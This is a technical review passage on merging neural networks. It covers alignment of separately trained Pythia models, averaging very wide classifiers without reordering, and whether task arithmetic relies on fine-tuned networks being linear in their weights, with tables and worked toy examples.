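After alignment, a mixture of 90% of one model and 10% of the other predicts WikiText much better than either original. Such a large improvement is unlikely to be chance. The training has probably adapted the interpolated models to Wikipedia's style.

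The alignment has more than enough adjustable parameters for this. In Pythia-1B, the rotation of the residual stream and the value-output changes have about 10 million in total, roughly 1% as many as the model has weights. People fine-tune language models with LoRA adapters of a similar size.

The reported barrier therefore compares interpolated models that have adapted to WikiText with endpoints that haven't. Pythia-6.9B has a reported barrier of 0.18, but its loss rises by 0.48 from its lowest point near one end of the interpolation to its peak in the middle. Pythia-70M's loss rises by the same amount, although its reported barrier is only 0.06. A fairer test would train the alignment on one kind of text and measure the barrier on another, or compare the interpolated models with endpoints fine-tuned on the same WikiText data.

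The main geometric result, that each pair of models has equivalent versions with a far lower barrier between them, still holds, and it is legitimate to use data to find those versions. But the size of the remaining barrier depends on the text used to measure it.

### Is the merged model any good?

Li and Shen also tested merged Pythia models on multiple-choice questions without further training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Pythia-1B. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and the other two tests cover science.

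| Test | Guessing | Original model | Merged, no alignment | Merged after dual matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 71.0 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| SciQ | 25 | 83.9 | 35.5 | 64.4 |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 56.7 | 29.1 | 37.2 |

The merged model kept about two thirds of the original's advantage over guessing on SciQ, but less than 40% on the other two tests. The lower barrier didn't help much. The older learned matching method left a barrier of 0.42 instead of 0.23, but its merged model scored almost the same, at 56.0%, 64.8% and 36.6%.

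Li and Shen suggest that training the alignment on more data would preserve more of these abilities. They used at most a few hundred million tokens, compared with the 300 billion used to pretrain each Pythia model. Aligning the largest pairs took about a day on four GPUs, which is far less compute than pretraining but far more than averaging experts from one base model. A sensible control would be to fine-tune one of the original models with the same data and compute, since anyone who wants a better model could do that instead.

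The method also requires both models to have the same architecture and the same tokeniser, the component that splits text into numbered tokens. If token 500 is "cat" in one model and "the" in the other, averaging their weights for token 500 mixes two unrelated words, and none of the changes described above would fix that.

Even a zero barrier wouldn't show that merging had combined two sets of skills. The two Pythia models in each pair were trained on nearly the same text, so each had few skills the other lacked. The HF-1.8B pair is a better test because its two models were trained on different data, but a low loss on Wikipedia articles wouldn't show whether the merged model kept the distinctive skills of each. A direct test would be to pretrain one model mainly on code and another mainly on medical text, with the same tokeniser, then align and merge them and compare the result with each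 original on that original's speciality.

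## Can separately trained networks be averaged without any alignment?

Alignment methods match similar parts of two networks before averaging them. Averaging can also work without alignment when the two networks rely on different units and so barely affect each other. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports this for image classifiers many times wider than usual.

### Averaging very wide networks

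The researchers trained pairs of networks from different random seeds and averaged each pair's weights without reordering them. They used ResNet-20, VGG-11 (a smaller relative of VGG-16) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The MLP had three hidden layers, each with 512 units at normal width and 8,192 at 16 times that width.

The averaged networks became steadily more accurate as width increased. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate they were than the original networks at the largest widths. The last column shows this difference when the researchers used weight matching before averaging. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST's digits.

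| Network | Dataset | Width | Points lost, no reordering | Points lost, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP | Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

These figures are rough because each comes from only three pairs and some vary by several points between pairs. Weight matching did worse than no reordering in three of the four rows, although the researchers write elsewhere that it tends to lower the barrier at every width.

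The networks averaged without alignment were right almost as often as the originals, but their loss was much higher because they were less confident. The researchers corrected this by multiplying all of a network's class scores by a single number, fitted on a fifth of the test images. This brought the loss barriers on the remaining images to between 0.01 and 0.09. Without this correction, the networks don't have linear mode connectivity by the usual definition. For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the researchers also recomputed the batch normalisation statistics after averaging, which has much the same effect as REPAIR.

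The researchers shuffled the units of both networks at random before averaging, to test whether very wide networks average well because their units end up in the same order. The widest networks still averaged well, so their success doesn't depend on any particular order.

### Two networks in one set of weights

A version of the |x| network with spare units shows how this can happen. Suppose networks A and B each have four hidden units but use only two of them:

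| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | \|x\| |
| B | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | \|x\| |
| Average | ½, −½, ½, −½ | ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½\|x\| |

The averaged network's output has the right shape but half the correct height. When A and B had only two units each and used them in opposite orders, the averaged network's output was zero everywhere.

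The same thing happens in deeper networks under two conditions. A_ℓ and B_ℓ are the two networks' weights in layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and b_ℓ are their activations.

- **Reciprocal orthogonality:** each network's weights ignore the other's activations, so A_ℓ b_{ℓ−1} = 0 and B_ℓ a_{ℓ−1} = 0 in every layer after the first.
- **Additivity:** applying relu to the sum of the two networks' inputs to a layer gives the same result as applying it to each and then adding. This holds for any unit where the two inputs have the same sign or one of them is zero.

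Take a network with three layers of weights and no added constants. Both networks receive the same input x, so by additivity the first layer of the average outputs

relu(½(A₁ + B₁)x) = ½(a₁ + b₁)

The second layer multiplies this by its own averaged weights:

½(A₂ + B₂) · ½(a₁ + b₁) = ¼(A₂a₁ + A₂b₁ + B₂a₁ + B₂b₁)

The two middle terms are zero by reciprocal orthogonality, so after relu the layer outputs ¼(a₂ + b₂). In the last layer the cross terms vanish again, leaving

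⅛(A₃a₂ + B₃b₂)

which is one eighth of the sum of the two networks' class scores. In general, layer ℓ outputs 2^(−ℓ) times the sum of the two networks' activations. The averaged network is therefore an ensemble of the originals inside a single network, except that its scores are too small.

Shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest, so accuracy stays the same, but the loss rises. Suppose A scores a picture 8 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and B scores it 4 and 0. An ordinary ensemble would average these to 6 and 0, giving "cat" a probability of 99.8% and a loss of about 0.002. The averaged network's scores are 1.5 and 0. "Cat" is still highest, but its probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20. Multiplying the averaged network's scores by four gives exactly the ensemble's scores.

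The two networks contribute equally to the ensemble only at the midpoint. With 70% of A's weights and 30% of B's, three layers multiply A's contribution by 0.7³ = 0.343 and B's by 0.3³ = 0.027, so A supplies 93% of the result.

Measurements on the real networks broadly agree with this account. As width increased, each network's weights responded less to the other's activations in every layer after the first. The averaged network's final scores also pointed in almost the same direction as the ensemble's. Activations shrank with depth in the MLP, as predicted, but not in VGG-11 or ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation scaled them back up.

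Weight matching can't work this way. It is meant to make the two networks' weights as similar as possible, but if the weights were identical, each network would respond to the other's activations exactly as it does to its own, and reciprocal orthogonality would fail completely.

A flatter loss doesn't explain the result either. The researchers moved one network in a random direction by the distance between the two networks, and at large widths its accuracy and loss hardly changed. But a random step of fixed length has little effect on a wide network simply because it is spread over so many weights. The averaged networks' predictions also became less confident, which shouldn't have happened if flatness were the reason averaging succeeded.

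### The role of idle units and weight decay

In the |x| example, A and B use different units by design. Wide networks can also end up using almost entirely different units by chance, if each leaves most of its units idle. If each network used two units out of 1,000, chosen at random, they would share a unit only about 0.4% of the time. Having so few active units would also explain why randomly reordering the units does no harm.

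The researchers found that most units in the wide networks received inputs close to zero on every image. As width increased, the share of these idle units grew and the two networks' active units overlapped less. The researchers link this to low-rank weights. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and the output of a low-rank matrix doesn't depend on most directions in its input. One network's activations are therefore likely to fall mostly in directions that don't affect the output of the other network's weights.

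Low rank doesn't guarantee idle units, though. A matrix with identical rows has rank one but drives every unit equally. The researchers acknowledge this gap and report that rank and the number of active units changed together in their experiments.

Both depend on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Most of the experiments used a fairly strong weight decay of 0.003. When the researchers reduced it to 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers even at great width, and neither condition held any longer. (One sentence in the paper's appendix states the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

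Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, prove a related result for networks trained on different tasks. For a linear model with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the weights after t training steps are

θ_t = (1 − ηλ)^t θ₀ + a weighted sum of the training inputs

where θ₀ here means the random starting weights. Training adds only multiples of the inputs, while weight decay gradually erases the random start. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, about 5% of the random start remains if λ = 0.003, but 90% remains if λ = 0.0001.

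Now suppose a second model learns from inputs perpendicular to the first model's. Once its random start has faded, its weights have no effect on the first model's inputs, so one can add the two sets of weights and keep both models' predictions. For an input x from the first task, the change in the prediction is at most

f′₀(x) · e^(−λt) + Cε

where f′₀ is the second model before training, ε is the largest dot product between inputs from the two tasks, and C is a constant. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove bounds of this kind for linear models, ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and deep networks without a non-linear function. For deep ReLU networks, their result covers only the ideal case of exactly perpendicular inputs and unlimited training.

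The theorem doesn't apply to the wide classifiers, because both networks in each pair learned from the same images. But it shows why weight decay might matter there too. Without weight decay, leftover random weights would make each network respond to the other's activations.

The two conditions don't fully explain the barriers. Adding batch normalisation, or connections that skip over a layer, lowered the MLP's barriers but had little effect on how strongly each network's weights responded to the other's activations.

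### Reordering units to keep networks apart

If interference is the problem, one can reorder units to reduce it rather than rely on chance. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, November 2026) presents a method for this. If A and B both used the first two of their four units to compute |x|, weight matching would line up B's active units with A's. The new method would instead move B's active units to the last two positions, which are idle in A.

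For each hidden layer, it looks for the reordering P of B's units that minimises

‖A_{ℓ+1} P B_ℓ‖² + ‖B_{ℓ+1} Pᵀ A_ℓ‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how strongly A's next layer would respond to what B's current layer produces, and the second measures the reverse. This version uses only the weights and ignores relu. Another version uses the networks' actual activations on 1% of the training images.

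Reordering the neighbouring layers doesn't change either term, so each layer can be treated separately, unlike in weight matching. But the problem within a layer is harder, because how well a unit fits in one position depends on where the others go. Ito and colleagues solve it approximately by allowing blends of several orderings, improving the blend step by step, and then converting the result into an actual ordering.

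The table compares test accuracy in per cent after averaging pairs of networks trained on the same data. The MLPs have the normal 512 units per layer.

| Network and dataset | Original networks | No reordering | Weight matching | New method, weights | New method, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
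| VGG-11, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, 2× width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32× width, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 73.2 |

The clearest improvement is for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, where two networks of normal width can now be averaged without losing accuracy. Earlier experiments lost 1.3 points even with networks 16 times as wide. ResNet-20 still needs to be very wide, and weight matching remains better on MNIST.

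Adding the weights instead of averaging them keeps the class scores from shrinking, because the activations aren't halved at each layer. If the two conditions hold, the summed weights give the sum of the two networks' class scores. This is equivalent to task arithmetic with λ = 1 and a base model whose weights are all zero. Ito and colleagues measured accuracy and corrected loss across the triangle with corners at A, the reordered B and their sum, and found good performance throughout.

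### Combining networks trained on different data

Ito and colleagues also used addition to merge MLPs trained on MNIST with MLPs trained on Fashion-MNIST. The merged network's class scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of an ensemble. Its test loss over both datasets was 1.19 using activations and 1.22 using weights, compared with 1.54 for weight matching and 1.86 for plain averaging. The theorem on perpendicular inputs doesn't predict this success, because images with no negative pixel values generally aren't perpendicular. The new method reduces the overlap inside the networks instead.

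They then split CIFAR-10 into two sets of five classes and trained one network on each. With ResNet-20 at 16 times the normal width, the merged network reached 83.3% accuracy, more than the ensemble's 79.5%. MuDSC-Align, an existing method that matches units by both weights and activations, reached 65.3%. Weight matching was less accurate than plain averaging in all of these experiments. Networks trained on different classes may have few matching units, which would explain this result.

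These tests are easier in one way than they sound, because the merged network never has to determine which half of CIFAR-10 an image belongs to. Both networks use the same outputs, so the first output stands for the first class in either half.

Matching the ensemble is also a modest goal, because for every image, one of the two networks was not trained on anything like it, but its scores still count. The loss of 1.19 is far above the 0.08 and 0.34 that single MLPs achieved on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (after correcting their confidence). The merge preserves both networks' computations well, but adding their scores loses much of what each could do alone. Ito and colleagues suggest giving each task its own output layer, which might avoid this.

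### Fixing each unit's role in advance

Networks of ordinary width can also be easy to average if something makes each unit learn the same role in every training run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call this *neuron identifiability*. They study layers whose weights have the form

F + D ⊙ W

where F and D contain fixed numbers that are the same in every run, W contains the trainable weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The fixed part resembles a base model made of random numbers. Copies that share only their random starting weights usually can't be averaged, but here training can't overwrite the shared part.

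Suppose a layer has to learn two features, with weights (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). Its two units have fixed weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), and D leaves the trainable weights unchanged. If the first unit learns the first feature and the second unit learns the second, each needs to add only (0.5, 0.5), and the squared trainable weights sum to 1. If they swap features, the sum is 17. Training favours small weights, so every run should end in the first arrangement. Without the fixed weights, the sum would be 13 for both arrangements, and the one a run ended in would depend on its random initialization.

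Making the units formally different isn't enough for plain averaging to work. In some MLPs and ResNets, Bürgin and colleagues fixed a different random selection of each unit's incoming weights at zero, so that reordering the units would break the pattern. Plain averaging still gave high barriers. They suggest this is because data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs. Other pixels often provide the information missing from a blocked one, so a unit can still learn almost any role with little disadvantage. Fixing those weights at large random values instead worked much better, especially for MLPs on MNIST and to some extent for ResNets on CIFAR-10.

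The accuracy lost by averaging also depends on the data. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights on artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 directions. The averaged network's training accuracy was below that of the networks being averaged by 46.4 points with 2 directions, 15.7 with 8 and 6.1 with 32. With only two directions, many of the 64 units have similar fixed weights on the inputs they receive, so they can easily swap roles. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

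Fixed roles also restrict what a network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the fixed weights dominate, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to a network of random features and can't approximate some functions well.

### Do separate networks still need alignment?

Some separately trained networks can be averaged without alignment, but most networks people use still need it. At normal width, plain averaging lowered VGG-11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 26 points. The new reordering method makes that average work, but it is still a form of alignment, one that aims to separate the networks' active units instead of matching them.

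In the very wide networks, averaging works because the two sets of weights are almost unrelated, so a low barrier is weaker evidence than it seemed that two networks have learned the same features.

Averaging separately trained networks without alignment has limited practical value, because the networks often have to be far larger than normal. But placing two networks side by side in a network only twice as wide, with the weights between them set to zero, gives the exact sum of their outputs.

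The training method may also make networks easier to average but less accurate. Before merging, the ResNet-20s at 16 times the normal width scored 91.9% on CIFAR-10, while Jordan and colleagues got 94.4% from a merged ResNet-20 half as wide. The two studies' training differed in several ways, so weight decay may not explain the gap. But when *Do We Really Need Permutations?* used a different optimiser, Sophia, the unmerged networks became more accurate and the barriers grew. Only the MLP on MNIST still had a barrier close to zero.

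All of these results come from image classification, and the hardest real dataset was CIFAR-100. Small tasks probably leave more of a wide network unused than language modelling does. A large number of parameters alone doesn't seem to make alignment unnecessary, since the 7-billion-parameter language models that Li and Shen merged still needed it. Ito and colleagues leave transformers and language to future work.

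## Does a successful merge show that the network is linear in its weights?

Averaging works in very wide networks because each layer adds up two nearly separate computations, so the outputs don't have to change in proportion to the weights. But people often explain successful merges of experts from one base model by saying that fine-tuned networks are roughly linear in their weights. That claim can mean at least four things, and a merge can succeed without most of them being true.

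### Four meanings of "linear"

Two models have *low loss along the line* between their weights when the loss barrier between them is close to zero on a given task. The outputs of the interpolated models can change along the line in any way that keeps the loss low.

The *tangent approximation* is a claim about outputs. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. The approximation is

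f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes as one changes each weight of the base model. If the approximation holds, doubling a task vector doubles its effect on the output, and the effects of two task vectors add up.

*Cross-task linearity* is a claim about features, meaning the activations inside the network. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, use the term for two experts on different tasks that satisfy

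f_ℓ(x; αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α f_ℓ(x; θ₁) + (1 − α) f_ℓ(x; θ₂)

for every α from 0 to 1, where f_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ. In words, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the features.

*Weight disentanglement* is a claim about which inputs a task vector affects. It requires that

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ) if x belongs to task t

and that the output stays at f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks. The output on a task's own inputs can depend on λₜ in any way, including a very curved one.

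Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared pretrained and random networks using the disentanglement error, which measures departures from this ideal by how often adding one task's vector changes predictions on the other task's inputs. The error doesn't measure accuracy, so a network whose output never responded to its task vectors would be useless but still have an error of zero.

If the outputs interpolate exactly and the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual classification loss are, there is no barrier, because the loss of an average of two outputs is never above the average of their losses. But the lack of a barrier doesn't imply that the outputs interpolate exactly, since a classifier can keep choosing the right class all along a line in weight space while its scores curve.

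### Two small models

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. It outputs a² on every input from task 1 and b³ on every input from task 2. Both weights are 1 in the base model. The correct output for task 1 is 9, so fine-tuning on it changes a to 3. The correct output for task 2 is 8, so fine-tuning on it changes b to 2. The task vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and task arithmetic with λ = 1 gives a = 3 and b = 2. The merged model outputs 9 on task 1 and 8 on task 2, the same as each task's expert.

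This merge is perfect even though the model isn't linear in its weights. Halfway from the base model to the first expert, a is 2 and the output is 4, whereas a linear model would output 5, the average of 1 and 9. The tangent approximation is also inaccurate. The slope of a² at a = 1 is 2, so the approximation predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for the first expert instead of 9. For the second, it predicts 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 instead of 8.

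Now suppose a model outputs (a + b)x on every input, with both weights at 0 in the base model. In task 1, inputs are between 0 and 10 and the correct output is x, so its expert sets a to 1. In task 2, inputs are above 10 and the correct output is 3x, so its expert sets b to 3. The output is exactly linear in the weights for each x, so the tangent approximation has no error. The outputs also interpolate perfectly, and there is no loss barrier between the experts. But adding the task vectors gives 4x, which is wrong for both tasks. No value of λ works for both, because 4λ can't equal both 1 and 3.

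So linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good merge. The first model merges well because neither task vector changes the other task's outputs, while in the second model both do, so it merges badly.

### Is fine-tuned CLIP linear?

Linearity could still explain why real networks can be merged, and several researchers had suggested that it does. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the tangent approximation might hold over the whole distance. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP's image network with its tangent approximation at the base model and then applying the task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear range, the replacement would have made little difference.

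The table gives the percentage accuracy of merges of eight experts, with normalised accuracy in brackets. In the last row, the experts themselves were trained inside the tangent approximation.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary merge | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
| Same task vectors in the tangent approximation | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
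| Task vectors trained in the tangent approximation | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

Moving the task vectors into the tangent approximation lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points, though normalised accuracy rose at every model size. The drop implies that the network's accuracy must depend partly on behaviour the approximation leaves out.

Both happen because the replacement also makes the experts worse. The ordinary ViT-B/32 experts score about 90%, but dividing 57.1 by 0.819 suggests that the same experts average only about 70% in the tangent approximation. The merged model therefore keeps a larger share of a lower accuracy. The a² and b³ model is an extreme case. In its tangent approximation, the merged model matches the experts' outputs of 5 and 4, so merging loses nothing, but both outputs are far from the targets of 9 and 8.

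This also limits what the fall in merged accuracy shows. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take it as evidence that task arithmetic uses the non-linear part of the network. But a merged model can hardly do well if its experts do badly, so much of the fall may come from the experts rather than from how their task vectors combine. The result does rule out the simple explanation that merging works because fine-tuning is linear. The linear part supplies 8.7 of the 23.0 points gained over the base model for ViT-B/32, and 10.8 of the 20.7 for ViT-L/14.

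Subtracting task vectors gives a similar result. When the model had to keep 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, subtracting a task vector lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy on the targeted task to an average of 24.0% in the ordinary network and 14.8% in the tangent approximation. The tangent approximation is better at confining a change to one task, even when it is less accurate on that task.

Training the experts inside the tangent approximation restores most of their lost accuracy, because the weight changes are then optimised for a linear model. The resulting merges beat the ordinary ones by 3.4 to 5.8 points. Imposing linearity can therefore help merging, though ordinary merges don't depend on it. However, a linearised network takes two to three times as long to run and needs about twice the memory to train. With a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet classification, linearised training also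 lowered merged accuracy from 54.9% to 41.8%, because the experts were weaker.

### How far disentanglement extends

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also mapped the disentanglement error for pairs of tasks, varying λ₁ and λ₂ between −3 and 3. For ViT-B/32, the error grew once both task vectors were scaled beyond 1, with each vector changing many predictions on the other task's images. This is consistent with the common finding that the best λ is below 1 and with the damage that a single overlong task vector can do. The region of low error around the base model was larger in the tangent approximation and grew with model size.

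The error at the centre of these maps is zero by definition, because when λ₁ = λ₂ = 0, all the models being compared are the base model. Very small task vectors also change few predictions in almost any network, so low error close to the base model is unsurprising. The informative part is how far the low-error region extends, and whether it reaches values of λ large enough for the experts' skills to appear.

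Staying closer to the base model should also make the tangent approximation more accurate. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA and added a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, then compared its predictions with those of a linearised version. The table shows their results for classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The gap is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

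| Penalty strength | Distance from starting weights | Gap from linearised version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

Reducing the distance from 2.52 to 0.52 did not narrow the gap. The gap shrank only under the strongest penalties, and the very strongest reduced accuracy. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap from 0.210 to 0.138 with almost no loss of accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a penalty can efficiently bring fine-tuning into the linear range. They didn't merge any models, and their figures support only the weaker conclusion that a penalty brings fine-tuning somewhat closer to that range.

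### Do the features interpolate?

Cross-task linearity seems to contradict the CLIP result. Zhou and colleagues found that interpolating the weights of two experts gives a model whose features are close to the interpolated features of the experts. They tested small image networks trained on rotated digits and on separate groups of CIFAR-100 classes, as well as publicly released CLIP and T5 experts. In each case they compared the direction of the two sets of features, using cosine similarity, and their length. Both matched closely in the later layers, which they reported on in most detail.

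The pattern held for experts on different tasks, whose losses on any one task can differ greatly. Linear mode connectivity, which they define as nearly constant loss along the line, doesn't apply to such pairs, but their features can still interpolate smoothly.

This gives a plausible account of how merging combines skills. If averaging weights is like averaging features, a merged model passes on a mixture of what each expert computed. Zhou and colleagues tested whether such a mixture is useful. They ran two edited versions of ViT-B/32, each with a different task vector added, up to the ninth block of layers. They then averaged the features and passed them through the base model's remaining layers. The result could do both tasks, while features from only one edited model supported only that model's task. The later layers can evidently use both kinds of information from an average.

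The features can be nearly linear even when the tangent approximation fails, partly because the two claims use different reference points. The tangent approximation extends the slope at the base model out to the expert, so its error grows with distance. Cross-task linearity compares the interpolated model with the actual networks at both endpoints. In the a² model, the tangent approximation gives 5 for the expert's output instead of 9, an error of 4. Interpolating between the outputs at a = 1 and a = 3 gives 5 at the midpoint instead of 4, an error of only 1.

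Zhou and colleagues derive a bound that makes this precise. Up to terms of higher order, the interpolation error is at most

½ · α(1 − α) · c · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where c is the largest curvature of the output with respect to the weights. Doubling the distance between two experts can therefore quadruple the error. For a², the curvature is 2 and the distance is 2, so at the midpoint the bound is ½ × ¼ × 2 × 4 = 1, which is exactly the error found above. The bound follows from Taylor's theorem and applies to any smooth function, so it says what would make features interpolate but not why pretrained networks should have low curvature.

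Cosine similarity can also stay high when the interpolated model loses the differences between the experts, because most of a layer's features are the same in both and dominate the comparison. Suppose the experts' features are (10, 2) and (10, 0), so their average is (10, 1). If the interpolated model produced (10, 0), it would have lost everything that distinguished the first expert, but its cosine similarity with the correct average would still be 0.995. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by also reporting the similarity between the two experts as a baseline. That helps, but the baseline in this example is 0.981, so the interpolated model would still look clearly better.

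### Linear layers in a non-linear model

A stricter test subtracts the base model's features first and looks only at what fine-tuning changed. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, did this with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for maths, coding and translation. They followed the line from the base model to each expert and calculated a *non-linearity score*:

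average over α and β of ( ‖f(α) − f(β)‖ / ‖f(1) − f(0)‖ − |α − β| )²

where f(α) is the output at θ₀ + ατ, and α and β range from 0 to 1. If the output moves in a straight line at a steady rate, going a third of the way in weight space produces a third of the total change, and the score is zero.

The complete models were clearly non-linear by this measure. But when Dai and colleagues gave a single layer, attention block or feed-forward block a fixed input and interpolated only its weights, the score was close to zero for all three tasks and both model sizes.

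These results are compatible because a network can be non-linear in its weights even when each layer is linear in its own weights. For example, two layers with one weight each give the output b(ax). If both weights are 1 in the base model and 2 in the expert, the outputs are x and 4x. Halfway between the models, both weights are 1.5 and the output is 2.25x, whereas the average of the two outputs is 2.5x. They differ because the second layer's weight multiplies a change that the first layer has already made, and this happens many times in a deep network.

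Dai and colleagues used this finding to merge each part of the network separately. Linearity let them calculate the best scaling factors for each part directly from 30 examples per task, and the resulting models outperformed ordinary task arithmetic. They also report that parts are even closer to linear in merges of three experts than in merges of two. That comparison is doubtful because they scaled the task vectors by up to 1 in merges of two but only up to 0.7 in merges of three, and linear approximations are more accurate for smaller changes.

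### From linear features to disentanglement

Zhou and colleagues argue that cross-task linearity roughly implies weight disentanglement. Their theorem assumes that it holds for every pair of edited models, and that it is transitive: if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. For k task vectors with small enough scaling factors, it then follows that

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₖτₖ) ≈ g₀(x) + g₁(x) + … + gₖ(x)

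where each gₜ depends on only one task vector and g₀ depends on none.

But disentanglement also requires that each task vector leave the output unchanged on the other tasks' inputs, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The (a + b)x model satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, and its output is a sum of separate terms, but both terms affect the output on every input. Linear features therefore explain why the effects of task vectors add up, but not why each effect is limited to its own task's inputs.

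### Does every kind of pretraining produce disentanglement?

Most of the evidence for disentanglement comes from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, extended the tests to models that need a separate output layer for each fixed set of labels. They first trained that layer with the rest of the network frozen, then froze it and fine-tuned the rest. This avoids much of the disruption that a random output layer can cause.

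They found regions of low disentanglement error around every base model they mapped and concluded that disentanglement is a general result of pretraining. The merging results make this look less impressive. The table shows ViT-B/16's average accuracy over eight tasks, in per cent. "Output layers only" means the rest of the network is the unchanged base model.

| Pretraining | Output layers only | Best merge | Best λ |
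|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images, ImageNet-1k | 72.1 | 73.8 | 0.05 |
| Labelled images, ImageNet-21k | 80.7 | 81.7 | 0.05 |
| Filling in hidden parts of images (MAE) | 62.8 | 63.1 | 0.05 |
| Matching different views of an image (DINO) | 82.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Images with captions (CLIP), 400 million | 86.3 | 89.8 | 0.10 |
| Images with captions (CLIP), 2 billion | 86.0 | 89.6 | 0.15 |

For DINO the best value of λ was zero, so the best "merge" contained no task vectors, yet its normalised accuracy was still 90.9%. For every ViT-B/16 other than CLIP's, merging added less than two points, and the best λ was at most 0.05, which is small enough that a low disentanglement error is close to guaranteed. Hazimeh and colleagues acknowledge that most of the performance comes from the output layers, and they recommend training only these as an alternative that needs less compute.

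CLIP gained about 3.5 points from its task vectors and had the lowest disentanglement error, so the kind or amount of pretraining probably matters. The evidence for useful disentanglement in the other models is weak. They do better than experts that started from random weights, which can't be merged at all, but a low error near the base model doesn't mean that one can add skills at full strength.

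### What could cause it?

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, look for the cause of weight disentanglement in what they call *task-feature specialisation*, which means that different tasks rely on different internal features. Under the tangent approximation, task vector τ₂ leaves task 1 alone if

τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x from task 1

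If the two tasks use entirely separate features, the weights that τ₂ changes don't affect task 1's outputs, so the product is zero.

The proof is sound but covers a narrow case. It relies on the tangent approximation, which fails for ordinary CLIP experts, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complete specialisation rarely occurs in practice. They cite the nearly perpendicular columns of CLIP's weight matrices as a sign of partial specialisation. This is weak evidence, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular too.

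As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update to be perpendicular to each other and of unit length. It raised the accuracy of merged models from 70.3% to 73.4% for ViT-B/32 and from 84.1% to 88.2% for ViT-L/14. The penalty also helped when they added it to other training methods, including training in the tangent approximation.

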